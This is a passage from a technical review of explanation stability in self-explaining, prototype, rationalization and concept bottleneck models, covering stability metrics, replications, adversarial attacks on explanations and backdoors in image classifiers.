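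The researchers measured stability on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, several small tables from the public UCI repository, and COMPAS. The COMPAS data contain people's demographic features and the reoffending risk scores that a private company's algorithm gave them. US courts use these scores in bail decisions. The researchers also trained a network on CIFAR-10 but only inspected its explanations by eye.

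Plots on a conference poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare the self-explaining network with different methods on different data sets. On five UCI tables, they compared it only with LIME and SHAP. On MNIST, they left out SHAP and compared it with LIME, saliency maps, integrated gradients and three other methods: gradient×input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness; layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards through the network; and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. For one image of a 7, the ratio was 6.23 for LIME, between 0.91 and 1.66 for the other five methods, and 0.01 for the self-explaining network.

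Arbitrarily small changes make little sense for COMPAS, whose features are categories, so the researchers compared each person only with similar people in the data. To illustrate the penalty's effect, they also compared two people whose records differed only in whether they were African American. The network trained with the penalty gave the two more consistent explanations than the network trained without it.

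Raising the penalty weight λ made explanations more stable on both COMPAS and a UCI table of breast cancer cases. A moderate penalty often improved accuracy too, which surprised the researchers, but raising it further eventually reduced accuracy. They suggest that the penalty also keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. On MNIST, the network without a penalty gave highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations for slightly altered copies of a digit, and a penalty weight of only 0.0002 made them steadier.

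### Is the comparison like for like?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a stronger search for the worst nearby input on the self-explaining network than on the post-hoc methods. Every step of the network is differentiable, so they could follow gradients. For the post-hoc methods they used Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients and chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones. They again allowed few trials, 40 per input for LIME and 200 for the other methods, which is too few to change each of an image's 784 pixels even once. Weaker searches understate the ratio, so the difference favoured the post-hoc methods and makes the self-explaining network's lead more convincing, provided the gradient search did not get stuck.

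Sampling noise, by contrast, raised the ratio for LIME and SHAP. Both methods estimated each explanation from only 100 samples. The denominator shrinks as *x′* approaches *x*, but this noise does not. If two runs differ by 0.05 by chance, the noise adds 0.5 to the ratio at a distance of 0.1 and 50 at a distance of 0.001.

The post-hoc methods also explained different models. On MNIST, they explained an ordinary convolutional network. In their earlier study of UCI data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to random forests, whose output changes in jumps. A poor score for LIME could therefore come from LIME itself or from erratic behavior in the model it was explaining.

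The different denominators matter only where the network learned its concepts. For the UCI and COMPAS datasets, the researchers set *h(x)* = *x*, so both ratios divide by the change in the input. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network learned *h*. Suppose the image of a digit changes by 0.5 and the weights change by 1. Dividing by the change in the image gives a ratio of 2. The reported ratio divides by the change in the concept values instead, so it is 0.1 if they change by 10 and 10 if they change by 0.1.

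Dividing by the change in the concepts can favour either side. As with P3, an erratic encoder makes the network look more stable, while an input change that barely moves the concepts can produce a large ratio. To compare the MNIST result with a saliency map, one would have to multiply the result by the change in the concepts and divide it by the change in the pixels.

The numerator clearly favours the self-explaining network on MNIST. Like the penalty, it leaves out changes in the concept values, which the user also sees. This problem does not arise for the UCI and COMPAS tables, where the "concepts" are the input values themselves.

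The formula also doesn't adjust for the size of an explanation, so a method that halved all its scores would halve its estimate. Logistic regression uses the same weights for every input, so its estimate would be zero, the best possible, however badly it predicted. A low estimate is therefore meaningful only for a model that is also accurate.

The UCI results are easier to interpret, but they cover only LIME and SHAP, the two methods affected by sampling noise. The gradient methods, which are more stable, were tested only on MNIST, where the denominators differ between methods and the concepts do not count as part of the explanation. In a further test, the researchers divided by the change in the input for every method, but they used random noise instead of a search.

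The results for different values of λ are better evidence that the penalty works, because they use the same formula and architecture throughout. The COMPAS results are especially useful because the score there compares real records rather than searching with gradients, so the penalty cannot have improved it by making gradients useless to the search. They show that, on a table with a few features, the penalty makes the weights more stable across similar people in the dataset.

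### Accuracy and replications

Stable explanations are worth little if the model predicts badly, and NIPS reviewers complained that the first version of the paper gave no precise accuracies. One noted that an MNIST error rate of "<3%" was not competitive, and that the paper described the UCI results only as competitive.

The published version gives more accuracy figures. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used. The model with this penalty made 41 more errors on the 10,000 test images, an increase of almost half. The model they used for their illustrations scored 99.03%. The paper still describes the UCI results only as "competitive".

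On COMPAS, the network scored 82.02% and logistic regression scored 78.54%. This shows that weights that vary with the input improve on fixed ones, but it doesn't show that the network matches an ordinary neural network. The researchers attribute both low scores to people with identical features but different labels, even though they had removed the cases whose labels disagreed with a strong majority. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 78.56%, which they call on par for a model of its size.

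Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, retrained the self-explaining network as a baseline for their own design. They used two further image sets, FashionMNIST (photographs of clothing) and QuickDraw (sketches), and averaged four runs on each set:

| Data | Self-explaining, 2018 paper | Self-explaining, Parekh and colleagues | Ordinary network, Parekh and colleagues |
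|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7–99.11% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST | – | 84.2% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.56% | 77.8% | 84.7% |
| QuickDraw | – | 85.5% | 85.3% |

The accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are close to those reported in 2018, which supports this part of the original result. But the self-explaining network was less accurate than the ordinary one, by about six percentage points on FashionMNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet18, a standard and fairly deep design, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap. Parekh and colleagues also found that the self-explaining network's explanations involved many more concepts than those of their own model. Depending on the threshold, most of its concepts counted as relevant to a prediction, which makes an explanation hard to understand even when it is stable.

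The four students who rebuilt the network from scratch matched the original accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS, but as they raised λ, accuracy fell significantly more than the original paper had reported. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they warn that many factors could explain the difference and that it does not invalidate the original result. They wrote their own code partly because the public version, which the original researchers had not officially released with the paper, seemed to contain a major bug. The other student project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, trained the network with values of λ from 0.0001 to 1, but used these runs to compare the network's accuracy with that of the project's own variant. Neither project reports a new comparison of the network's stability with that of LIME or the gradient methods.

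The trade-off also appears outside classification. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* reports that a self-explaining network that learned to allocate capacity in a mobile network earned slightly less reward at λ = 0.001 than an ordinary neural network, and attributes the gap to the stability penalty.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), which introduces a rival penalty for ordinary networks, partially repeats the stability test. The researchers trained the self-explaining network ten times on the breast cancer data and found that its design "seriously impaired its accuracy". They also scored how much explanations changed between nearby inputs, with lower scores meaning more stability. LIME's explanations scored 0.00075 for the self-explaining network and 0.0024 for an ordinary network with the rival penalty tuned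 for accuracy, so the self-explaining network seems to have learned a smoother function. But when the researchers strengthened the rival penalty until both models were about equally inaccurate, LIME's score for the ordinary network fell to 0.000024.

The self-explaining network's own weights scored 0.0021, almost three times the score of LIME's explanations of the same network, which reverses the 2018 ranking. The two scores may be on different scales, since LIME explained the output probability and the weights need not measure effects on a probability. Still, the result fits the suspicion that LIME did badly in 2018 partly because of the models it was used to explain.

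### A test on firmware, without the penalty

*Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a 2026 workshop paper by Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues, reports explanations that barely change while accuracy collapses. Their network detects malicious firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. They converted the first 1,024 bytes of each file into a 32-by-32 greyscale image, with one pixel per byte.

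The data contain 38,073 benign files, 711 malware files and 103 files of "hackware", meaning security tools that are not necessarily malicious but that antivirus programs may flag. Labeling every file "benign" would give an accuracy of 97.91%. The network learned eight concepts and scored 99.38%, only 1.47 percentage points higher.

Georgiades and colleagues set the weight of the stability penalty to zero and trained the network only to classify clean files. They then attacked the label, changing each pixel by at most 4 on a 0-255 scale. They used single-step FGSM, PGD with ten steps, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum so that each step also depends on the direction of earlier ones. FGSM reduced accuracy to about 10%, and the other two reduced it to about 3%. They report that the attacks disproportionately affected the two rare classes. At 3% accuracy, though, the network must also have misclassified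 at least 96% of the benign files.

Stability was measured by the cosine similarity between vectors before and after an attack. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Under the PGD attack, the average similarity was 0.978 for the concepts, 0.992 for the weights and 0.957 for the contributions (each concept multiplied by its weights). The other attacks gave similar values.

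The control was an ordinary convolutional network with almost the same number of parameters. Under PGD it kept 46% accuracy, and its internal features had a similarity of 0.990. It was more accurate under attack and at least as stable by this measure, although it had no concepts or relevance weights. Georgiades and colleagues accept that high similarity is not unique to self-explaining networks. In their view, the advantage of the design is that an analyst can inspect the concepts and weights separately.

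The researchers also removed concepts to check that they mattered. Removing the concept with the largest contribution reduced accuracy on clean files from 99.38% to 7.92%, and removing the top two reduced it to 2.29%. Accuracy was 98.29% without the least important concept and 98.20% with only the most important one. The large drops show that the top concept provides most of the evidence for "benign", but they are not surprising, because the model's scores are sums of these contributions. The 98.29% and 98.20% figures are within half a percentage point of the accuracy of always answering "benign", so they give little evidence that the concepts separate malware from ordinary files.

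To compare the self-explaining network with post-hoc methods, Georgiades and colleagues converted its explanations into pixel scores. They multiplied each concept's contribution by the gradient of that concept with respect to the pixels and added up the results. They compared these maps with those from SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a network's late convolutional layers. Under FGSM, SHAP and integrated gradients were more stable than the self-explaining network, which was moderately stable, and Grad-CAM was consistently unstable. The network's explanations thus looked less stable in pixels than in concepts, where they looked almost unchanged. In the 2018 ranking, integrated gradients was less stable than the self-explaining network, but Georgiades and colleagues used a network without a penalty and a different measure.

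### Why the similarity stays high when the label flips

The model combines concepts and weights in a fixed sum of products, so the attacks could change the label only by changing the concepts or weights. Georgiades and colleagues conclude instead that the attacks mainly disturb this combination and leave the concepts intact. The changes to the concepts or weights had little effect on cosine similarity.

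A model with two classes and two concepts shows how this happens. Let the weights be 1 and 1 for "benign" and 1.1 and −0.5 for "malware", whatever the input. An attack halves the second concept:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Score for "benign" | Score for "malware" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 |
| After the attack | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.75 |

The model now predicts "malware". The cosine similarity is 0.999 for the concepts, 1 for the weights, and 0.999 for the contributions to both classes together. The first concept is large, so it dominates the similarity, but it supports both classes almost equally. The label therefore depends on the second concept, which is too small to affect the similarity.

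Cosine similarity can also be close to 1 despite fairly large changes in the concept values. A similarity of 0.978 corresponds to an angle of 12 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 21% of their length. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so it would still be 1 if every concept value doubled. Two lists of eight random numbers between 0 and 1 typically have a similarity of about 0.75, so to judge a score of 0.978, one would need to know how similar the concepts are for two unrelated benign files.

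The similarity measure also covers the weights for all three classes at once, but a user sees only those for the predicted class. When the label flips from "benign" to "malware", the user sees a different set of weights, even if every number in the model has barely changed.

A high score in this experiment means that an attack on the label left the concepts and weights pointing in roughly the same direction. Georgiades and colleagues propose that an analyst take a closer look when a file's label changes but its concepts stay similar, though they add that an adaptive attacker could manipulate this warning sign. They list as limitations that they used only one data set, one random seed and one number of concepts, and note that the altered bytes might not form a working program.

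The experiment did not use stability training, so it cannot show whether such training works. It also does not show that the explanations would resist an attacker, since the attacks never tried to change them. Stability is not obviously desirable when the label has flipped, because an explanation of "benign" should differ from an explanation of "malware". Testing the stability penalty would require training the same network with and without it, then searching for the input that most changes the displayed concepts and weights while the label stays fixed.

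## Attacks on the concepts of self-explaining models

Zheng and colleagues ran half of this test in 2019. They searched for small changes to an image that alter the displayed concepts but not the label, and found them for two published self-explaining models. In one of these models, the weights on the concepts are constants that an attack cannot change, but the attacks still changed the explanations. The study did not compare networks with and without the penalty.

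The weak point is the concept encoder, because nothing in the training penalises an encoder whose output jumps when the image barely changes.

### Giving a 9 the concepts of a 2

Zheng and colleagues trained the self-explaining network on MNIST with twelve concepts, using code from its designers. In their example, an ordinary 9 and an ordinary 2 have very different concept values. The attack takes an image *x* of the 9 and a target image *x_t* of the 2, and solves

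$$\min_{\|x^*-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|h(x^*) - h(x_t)\|_2 + \mu\, L_y\big(f(x^*),\, y\big)$$

The first term measures how far the altered 9's concept values are from those of the 2. The second is the classification error for the label *y* = 9, which rises if the network stops classifying the image as a 9. μ balances the two terms. The researchers searched with PGD and let each pixel change by up to ε = 0.3.

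The attack moved the concept values of the 9 close to those of the 2. A user would see a picture of a 9, the label "9", and a list of concepts that fits a 2. The weights θ hardly changed. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the weights to respond as if the input were a 2, and they left open why this happened.

The form of the model partly explains this result. The network computes its scores from the weights θ and the concept values *h* alone. If both had matched those of a 2, the label would have changed, which the attack penalises, so the weights had to stay different from those of a 2. For these images, the concept values of a 2 multiplied by the weights of a 9 still give "9". The weights must therefore determine the label more than the concepts do, which fits a design that puts most of its capacity into the weight network. A user learns little about the reason for the label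 from the concept values.

To test the attack on the whole test set, Zheng and colleagues measured three distances between concept values for each image:

- the distance to the most similar image of the same digit
- the distance to the most similar image of a different digit
- the smallest distance to an image of a different digit that the attack could reach without changing the label

For unaltered images, the distance within a digit was much smaller than the distance between digits, as it should be. After the attack, the distance to a different digit was even smaller than the distance within a digit had been before it. An altered 9 could resemble some other digit more closely than an unaltered 9 resembles the 9 most like it. The comparison even favoured the unaltered images, because the researchers searched all pairs in the test set for the natural distances but tried only 100 random targets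 for the attack.

### Constant weights and a failed explanation

The other model was PrototypeDL, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is a prototype network, which explains a prediction by the input's similarity to learned examples. An encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, and the model measures the distance from this list to each stored prototype. These distances are its concept values, and a final layer multiplies them by weights that are the same for every image. Each prototype belongs to a digit and can be displayed as a picture, so the explanation for a "2" should be that the image lies closest to a prototype of a 2.

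Zheng and colleagues trained PrototypeDL with 15 prototypes and attacked it without a target. They wanted the image to move away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards all the others. Write *D(x, y)* for the root-mean-square distance from *x* to the prototypes of class *y*, and *R(x, y)* for the same average over the prototypes of every other class. The attack solves

$$\max_{\|x^*-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; D(x^*,y) - a\,R(x^*,y) - b\,L_y\big(f(x^*),y\big) - c\,\|h(x^*)\|_2$$

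with constants *a*, *b* and *c*. The term with *b* protects the label. The last term discourages large distances, and the researchers included it because it produced altered images that held up better when a person inspected them. They again used PGD with ε = 0.3.

They publish all 15 distances for five digits. The table shows how far each image moved from the prototype it was originally closest to, and which prototype was closest afterwards:

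| Digit | Distance to original closest prototype, before | Same prototype, after | Closest prototype after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.29 | a 0, at 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | a 2, at 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | a 0, at 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | a 0, at 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 1.07 | another 7, at 0.95 |

After the attack, the model still answers "2" for the 2, but the explanation is now that the image most resembles a 0. The researchers say the attacked images point to the wrong prototypes, but the closest prototype to the 7 is still a 7.

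The altered 2 is not very close to a 0 either. Its distances to the prototypes ranged from 0.23 to 2.34 before the attack and from 0.94 to 1.63 afterwards, so it ended up moderately far from all of them. The attack removed the evidence for a 2 without creating strong evidence for another digit. The same pattern holds across the whole test set. Nearly all unaltered images were closer to the prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other, as measured by *D*. After the attack, the distances to the correct digit and to the closest wrong digit had almost the same distribution.

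The label can stay the same because the final layer uses all 15 distances, while a person looks mainly at the smallest. The layer turns 15 distances into ten scores, which leaves at least five independent directions in which the distances could change without affecting any score. The encoder may not be able to produce every such change, but the scores can also change without changing the label, as long as the highest one remains the highest.

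### What the local Lipschitz estimate misses

PrototypeDL is perfectly stable by the standard set for self-explaining models. Its weights never change, so it meets P3 everywhere with *L* = 0, and its local Lipschitz estimate is zero at every input. In the attack on the 2, the published distances imply that the vector of 15 concept values moved by 2.44, or 40% of its original length. The estimate is the change in the weights divided by this distance, which is 0/2.44 = 0.

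Logistic regression also scores zero, but its score is accurate because its concepts are the input features themselves, so a small change in the input can only make a small change in what the user sees. PrototypeDL has a deep network between the input and the concepts, and the estimate leaves out this network's effect on the explanation.

When the weights can vary, the estimate also steers the search away from the most harmful inputs. Take the 9 with a loop of 0.9, a stroke of 0.8 and an opening of 0.1, with weights of 2.0, 1.5 and −3.0. Suppose that two altered copies both shift the weights slightly, by 0.05 in total:

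| | Loop | Stroke | Opening | Change in concepts | Change in weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Copy B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The explanation of copy A is indistinguishable from that of the original. In copy B, the loop's contribution falls from 1.8 to about 0.6 and the stroke's rises from 1.2 to about 2.4. The score for "9" stays near 2.7, and the score for "4" reaches only about 2.35. If the other digits also stay below 2.7, the label is unchanged, but the main reason for it has switched from the loop to the stroke.

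The estimate reports only the largest ratio, which is the 5 from copy A, and discards copy B. The more an attack changes the concepts, the lower its ratio. The ratio of 0.01 for a 7 in the 2018 comparison is therefore consistent with all of Zheng and colleagues' findings.

To cover this weakness, a test would count the concept values as part of the explanation and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the image, as the original formula for post-hoc methods does. The image of the attacked 2 changed by at most 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, so the ratio would be at least 2.44/8.4 = 0.29 instead of zero.

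### How far the 2019 evidence goes

The attack allowed large changes to each pixel, although their exact size is uncertain because Zheng and colleagues give the limit as 0.3 without stating the scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as in the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a pixel could change by 76 steps out of 255, more than nine times what Ghorbani and colleagues allowed for photographs. Changes of this size are visible as grey speckle, even if the digit remains easy to read. If the code first standardised the pixel values, as is common for MNIST, 0.3 is only about 24 steps.

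The test set results are presented as box plots, which show that the distances shifted but not the share of images on which the attack succeeded. MNIST images are also small and simple, and the experiment does not establish how small a change to a photograph or a medical scan would have the same effect.

The experiment shows that a stable θ alone does not make the explanation stable. Because neither model had any protection for its encoder, it does not show whether training could make the concepts stable as well. Zheng and colleagues propose two remedies: adversarial training of the encoder against attacks like theirs, and an additional condition that limits how fast *h(x)* may change relative to *x*.

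### Networks that compare parts of images

Later prototype networks handle photographs by comparing parts of an image instead of the whole. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works. A deep network, often trained beforehand on other images, turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region. The model compares each prototype *p* with every vector *z* in the grid and keeps the best match:

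$$s = \max_z \; \log \frac{\|z-p\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p\|^2 + \eta}$$

Here η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A final layer adds up the scores, with positive weights from each prototype to its own class. The user sees the matching region next to the training image the prototype came from, for example a bird's head beside the head of a known species.

The weights of the final layer are fixed after training, so the local Lipschitz estimate would be zero for ProtoPNet as well. The similarity formula adds to the problem because it is most sensitive where the match is closest. With η = 0.0001, raising the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the score from 4.6 to 2.4, while the same increase from 1 lowers it by only 0.04. An attacker gains most by disturbing the best matches, which are the ones the explanation shows.

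According to Schlinge and colleagues, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that ProtoPNet struggles with adversarial examples and even with image compression artefacts. A patient's scan could therefore receive a different explanation because someone saved the file in another format.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested whether prototypes make a model's label harder to attack, since an attacker might have to fool them too. The model was a prototype network trained on images of ballots. The attacker had no access to its parameters and targeted only the label. Measured by accuracy, the network was as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

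*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) describes XSEC, a prototype network for tables of security data, such as the features of a web page that might be a phishing site. XSEC limits how fast its encoder's output can change. Each prototype has a fixed mask that selects some of the input features. To explain a prediction, XSEC adds up the masks of the prototypes that match best, weighted by their similarity scores.

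The researchers adapted an existing attack to their model and used it on the explanations for the phishing data. The label stayed the same for 99.55% of the inputs. The average cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.754, which corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, so the explanations changed considerably. LIME's explanations changed much more under the same attack, with a similarity of 0.131.

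This comparison is biased in XSEC's favor because its masks and similarity scores are never negative. The cosine similarity of two XSEC explanations therefore cannot fall below zero, while LIME's scores can have either sign. If an XSEC explanation combines three of the ten masks for a class, there are also only 120 possible choices of masks. LIME's result may include sampling noise. In a separate test on the same data without any attack, two runs of LIME shared only 56% of their top ten features. The researchers did not test XSEC without the limit on its encoder, so it is unclear how much the limit helped.

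Shreekumar and colleagues also report "100% explanation stability", meaning that the same input gets the same explanation each time. Saliency maps pass this test too, although Ghorbani and colleagues easily disturbed them. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish robustness to adaptive attacks on explanations.

### When the attacker changes the model

The training data and the model itself are also open to manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took a prototype network called ProtoViT that recognises bird species and replaced its prototypes with parts of car photographs. They then adjusted the model to work with the new prototypes. They repeated the experiment with three versions of the underlying network:

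| Underlying network | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

The best version lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The other two lost more, but all three still identified most birds, even though their explanations compared the birds to cars. For one small seabird, the DeiT-Small version's most important evidence was that the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

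The accuracy was high because the researchers chose the car parts whose vectors inside the network were closest to those of the original prototypes. The calculation therefore changed as little as the available photographs allowed, while the pictures shown to the user changed completely. For the same reason, a match between two birds' wings in an unmanipulated model is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the two vectors are close, but people who see two similar pictures assume that the network compares them as a person would.

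Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network that they trained to classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer whenever a particular mark appears in the image. In the most successful version of one attack on the skin data, the mark changed the diagnosis in 91.0% of images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.6% to 87.5%. They trained this version to keep its explanations close to the original ones so that the mark would not stand out. In another attack, they let the explanations change freely, and the model displayed misleading evidence for the false diagnosis. On the same data, this attack succeeded in 97.3% of images and left accuracy on clean images at 87.6%.

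Inspecting the prototypes in advance would not reveal the backdoor, because the training images that illustrate them do not contain the mark. For some marks or corners of the image, however, the attack failed and the explanation highlighted the mark.

These attacks require control over the model or its training, and the backdoor changes the label, so they are not prediction-preserving attacks. They matter here because stability measures would not detect them. For example, the bird classifier with car prototypes can give similar birds the same absurd explanation. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be safer, since these first predict concepts that people have labelled and then predict the class from those concepts. A stripe on a wing is harder to swap for a headlight when the training data contain a label for "striped wing". Baniecki and Biecek did not test this and knew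 of no work on backdoors in such models.

### Models that select words

In a rationalization model for text classification, one network selects a subset of the input, called the rationale, and a second network predicts the class from it. For a beer review, the rationale might be "inviting copper color" and the prediction "positive". The rationale serves as an explanation because it is the only text the second network receives.

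In a rationalization model, the network that selects the words has the same role as a concept encoder. An attacker can try to make it select the wrong words, to change the label or to spoil the explanation. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested attacks that insert misleading text to change the label. The inserted text cannot affect the prediction if it is left out of the rationale. Under the strongest type of attack, rationalization models often lost less than 10% of their performance, while models that read the full text lost between 11% and 27%.

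Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, turned the attack on the rationale. They searched for a sequence of words *a* that, inserted into any text in a data set, changes the rationale as much as possible and the prediction as little as possible:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,D_z(z_{adv}, z_x) - \beta\, D_y(\hat{y}_{adv}, \hat{y}_x)\,\big]$$

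Here *D_z* measures the difference between the rationales before and after the insertion, *D_y* does the same for the predictions, and β balances the two. One form of the attack prevents the model from selecting the words it selected before. Another tries to make it select only the inserted words. The researchers ran 200 tests across five models and five data sets, including film reviews, hotel reviews and claims to be checked against a document. They scored the rationales only on texts whose label had not changed.

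All five models were vulnerable. For one of them, called SPECTRA, the researchers compared their attack on beer reviews with the handwritten insertions from the 2022 work:

| Attack on SPECTRA | Accuracy | Overlap with words that people marked | Inserted words that entered the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the rationale (2024) | 91.67% → 91.13% | 38.56 → 26.94 | 51% |
| Aimed at the label (2022) | 91.07% → 76.92% | 38.30 → 37.04 | 15% |

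The attack on the rationale barely affected accuracy but reduced the overlap with human judgement by almost a third. The attack on the label did the reverse. A model tested only against attacks on its predictions could appear robust even if its explanations are easy to disrupt. A test like that of Georgiades and colleagues, which attacks the label and measures the effect on the explanation, would not detect this problem.

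The altered texts show how the label can stay the same when the rationale changes. On the beer reviews, the rationale shifted towards commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected texts for one model. For another model, it shifted in 48.1% to passages unrelated to the beer's appearance, which the model was supposed to judge. Because the two networks train together, the predicting network can learn to get the right answer from fragments that mean nothing to a person. Similarly, the self-explaining network's weights still gave "9" when its concepts were those of a 2.

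Inserted words are easier to notice than altered pixels. Zhang and colleagues added 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each text, while the average beer review has 143. Many of the insertions were gibberish, so a person reading the review would see that something was wrong. But when a system processes thousands of reviews, nobody may be reading them, and a good rationale should leave out meaningless additions anyway.

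Replacing a small text encoder with BERT, a much larger pretrained one, improved the rationales on clean text but generally made them degrade more under attack. Training on words that people had marked as relevant did not protect the rationales either. Words found by attacking one model also disturbed the rationales of other models, though somewhat less, so an attacker does not always need access to the target model.

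Zhang and colleagues also tried adversarial training designed to protect the predictions. They trained one of the models on film reviews and on a reading-comprehension data set, with and without the altered texts, and then attacked its rationales. The training did not make the rationales significantly more robust, and on the film reviews the version with the smaller encoder became more vulnerable.

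## Adversarial training of concept predictors

Zheng and colleagues proposed adversarial training for the concept encoder in 2019. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) tried it on concept bottleneck models, which learn their concepts from human-supplied labels. Attacks on the concepts succeeded much less often after this training, but the researchers did not design any attack specifically for the defended models. On photographs of birds, the defended models also got more concepts wrong even without an attack.

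### Concepts with labels

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A concept encoder *h(x)* first predicts a fixed list of concepts that people have named and labelled in the training data. A second stage *q* then predicts the class from these concepts alone:

$$f(x) = q(h(x))$$

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. For a knee X-ray, the encoder might estimate the joint space and the size of any bone spurs, and the second stage uses these estimates to grade the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes.

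Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, contrast this design with the self-explaining network, which learns its concepts without labels and leaves users to work out what they mean. A bottleneck model's concepts have names from the start, but someone has to label the training images, which is expensive. The survey describes the self-explaining network's stability penalty as a heavy constraint on its concepts, because its formula contains the Jacobian of the encoder. This is a misreading, since the penalty subtracts the effect of changes in the concepts.

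The second stage also differs. A self-explaining network computes new relevance weights from the pixels of each image, whereas a bottleneck model uses the same second stage for every image, and the pixels affect the label only through the concept values. As with PrototypeDL, a useful test of stability therefore has to measure those values.

Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 backdoor in bottleneck models, called CAT, in which a particular set of substituted concept values triggers the attacker's desired prediction. Baniecki and Biecek knew of no backdoors in these models.

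### Removing and adding concepts

Sinha and colleagues used prediction-preserving attacks with three goals. An erasure attack removes one concept that the model considers present. An introduction attack adds concepts that were absent. A confounding attack does both, so that the new list of concepts differs as much as possible from the original.

They tested the attacks on three data sets:

- ConceptMNIST contains handwritten digits with 12 concepts. Ten of them state which digit the image shows, and the other two state whether the printed form of that digit has curved or straight lines.
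- CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. All photographs of a species have the same concept labels.
- OAI contains knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people at risk of arthritis. It has ten medical concepts with continuous values and a severity grade.

In principle, the attacker wants to maximise the number of concepts that cross the threshold between absent and present. A count has no slope for a gradient search to follow, so the search works with the concept scores:

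$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; P(x+\delta) + \beta\, D(x+\delta)$$

Here *D* measures how far the targeted concepts have moved in the direction the attacker wants, *P* rewards keeping the original prediction, and β balances the two. The search takes many small steps and stops if the label changes or a pixel reaches the limit ε.

In an example with knee X-rays, the attack raises the model's value for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone to a very high level while the severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusts the explanation might prescribe expensive medicine or even surgery for a problem the patient does not have.

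As with PrototypeDL's labels, the grade can stay the same when the concepts change, because the second stage turns ten concept values into a single number and many changes to the concepts don't affect that number.

A digit concept erased from the explanation can still support the label. Suppose that "is a 9" falls from 0.98 to 0.48, while no other digit concept rises above 0.3. A concept counts as present only at 0.5 or above, so "is a 9" disappears from the explanation. The second stage still receives 0.48, the highest of the ten digit values, and can still predict "9". Ten of the twelve concepts in ConceptMNIST restate the label, so this data set provides little evidence about explanations that give reasons for a label.

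For each data set, the researchers picked 500 test images at random and skipped those with a wrong label or very inaccurate concepts. On ordinary bottleneck models with jointly trained stages, the erasure attack succeeded for 67% of the targeted concepts on the digits, 66% on the birds and 62% on the knees, where success meant changing a concept's value by more than 2. A standard adversarial attack without the concept term succeeded for only 4%, 1% and 0%. Attacks on rationalization models showed the same pattern.

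### Why joint training made the concepts more fragile

Koh and colleagues had proposed several ways to train a bottleneck model, and Sinha and colleagues compared two of them. Both use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$$

In sequential training, the encoder first learns only the concepts (γ = 0). The second stage then learns to predict the class while the encoder stays frozen. In joint training, both stages learn at the same time, so errors in predicting the class also change the encoder.

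Joint training usually gives more accurate labels. On the bird data, the label error was 19% after joint training and 24% after sequential training. But the jointly trained concepts were less accurate, with an error of 13% instead of 7%, and were easier to erase on all three data sets. On the digit data, the erasure attack succeeded for 67% of concepts after joint training and 44% after sequential training.

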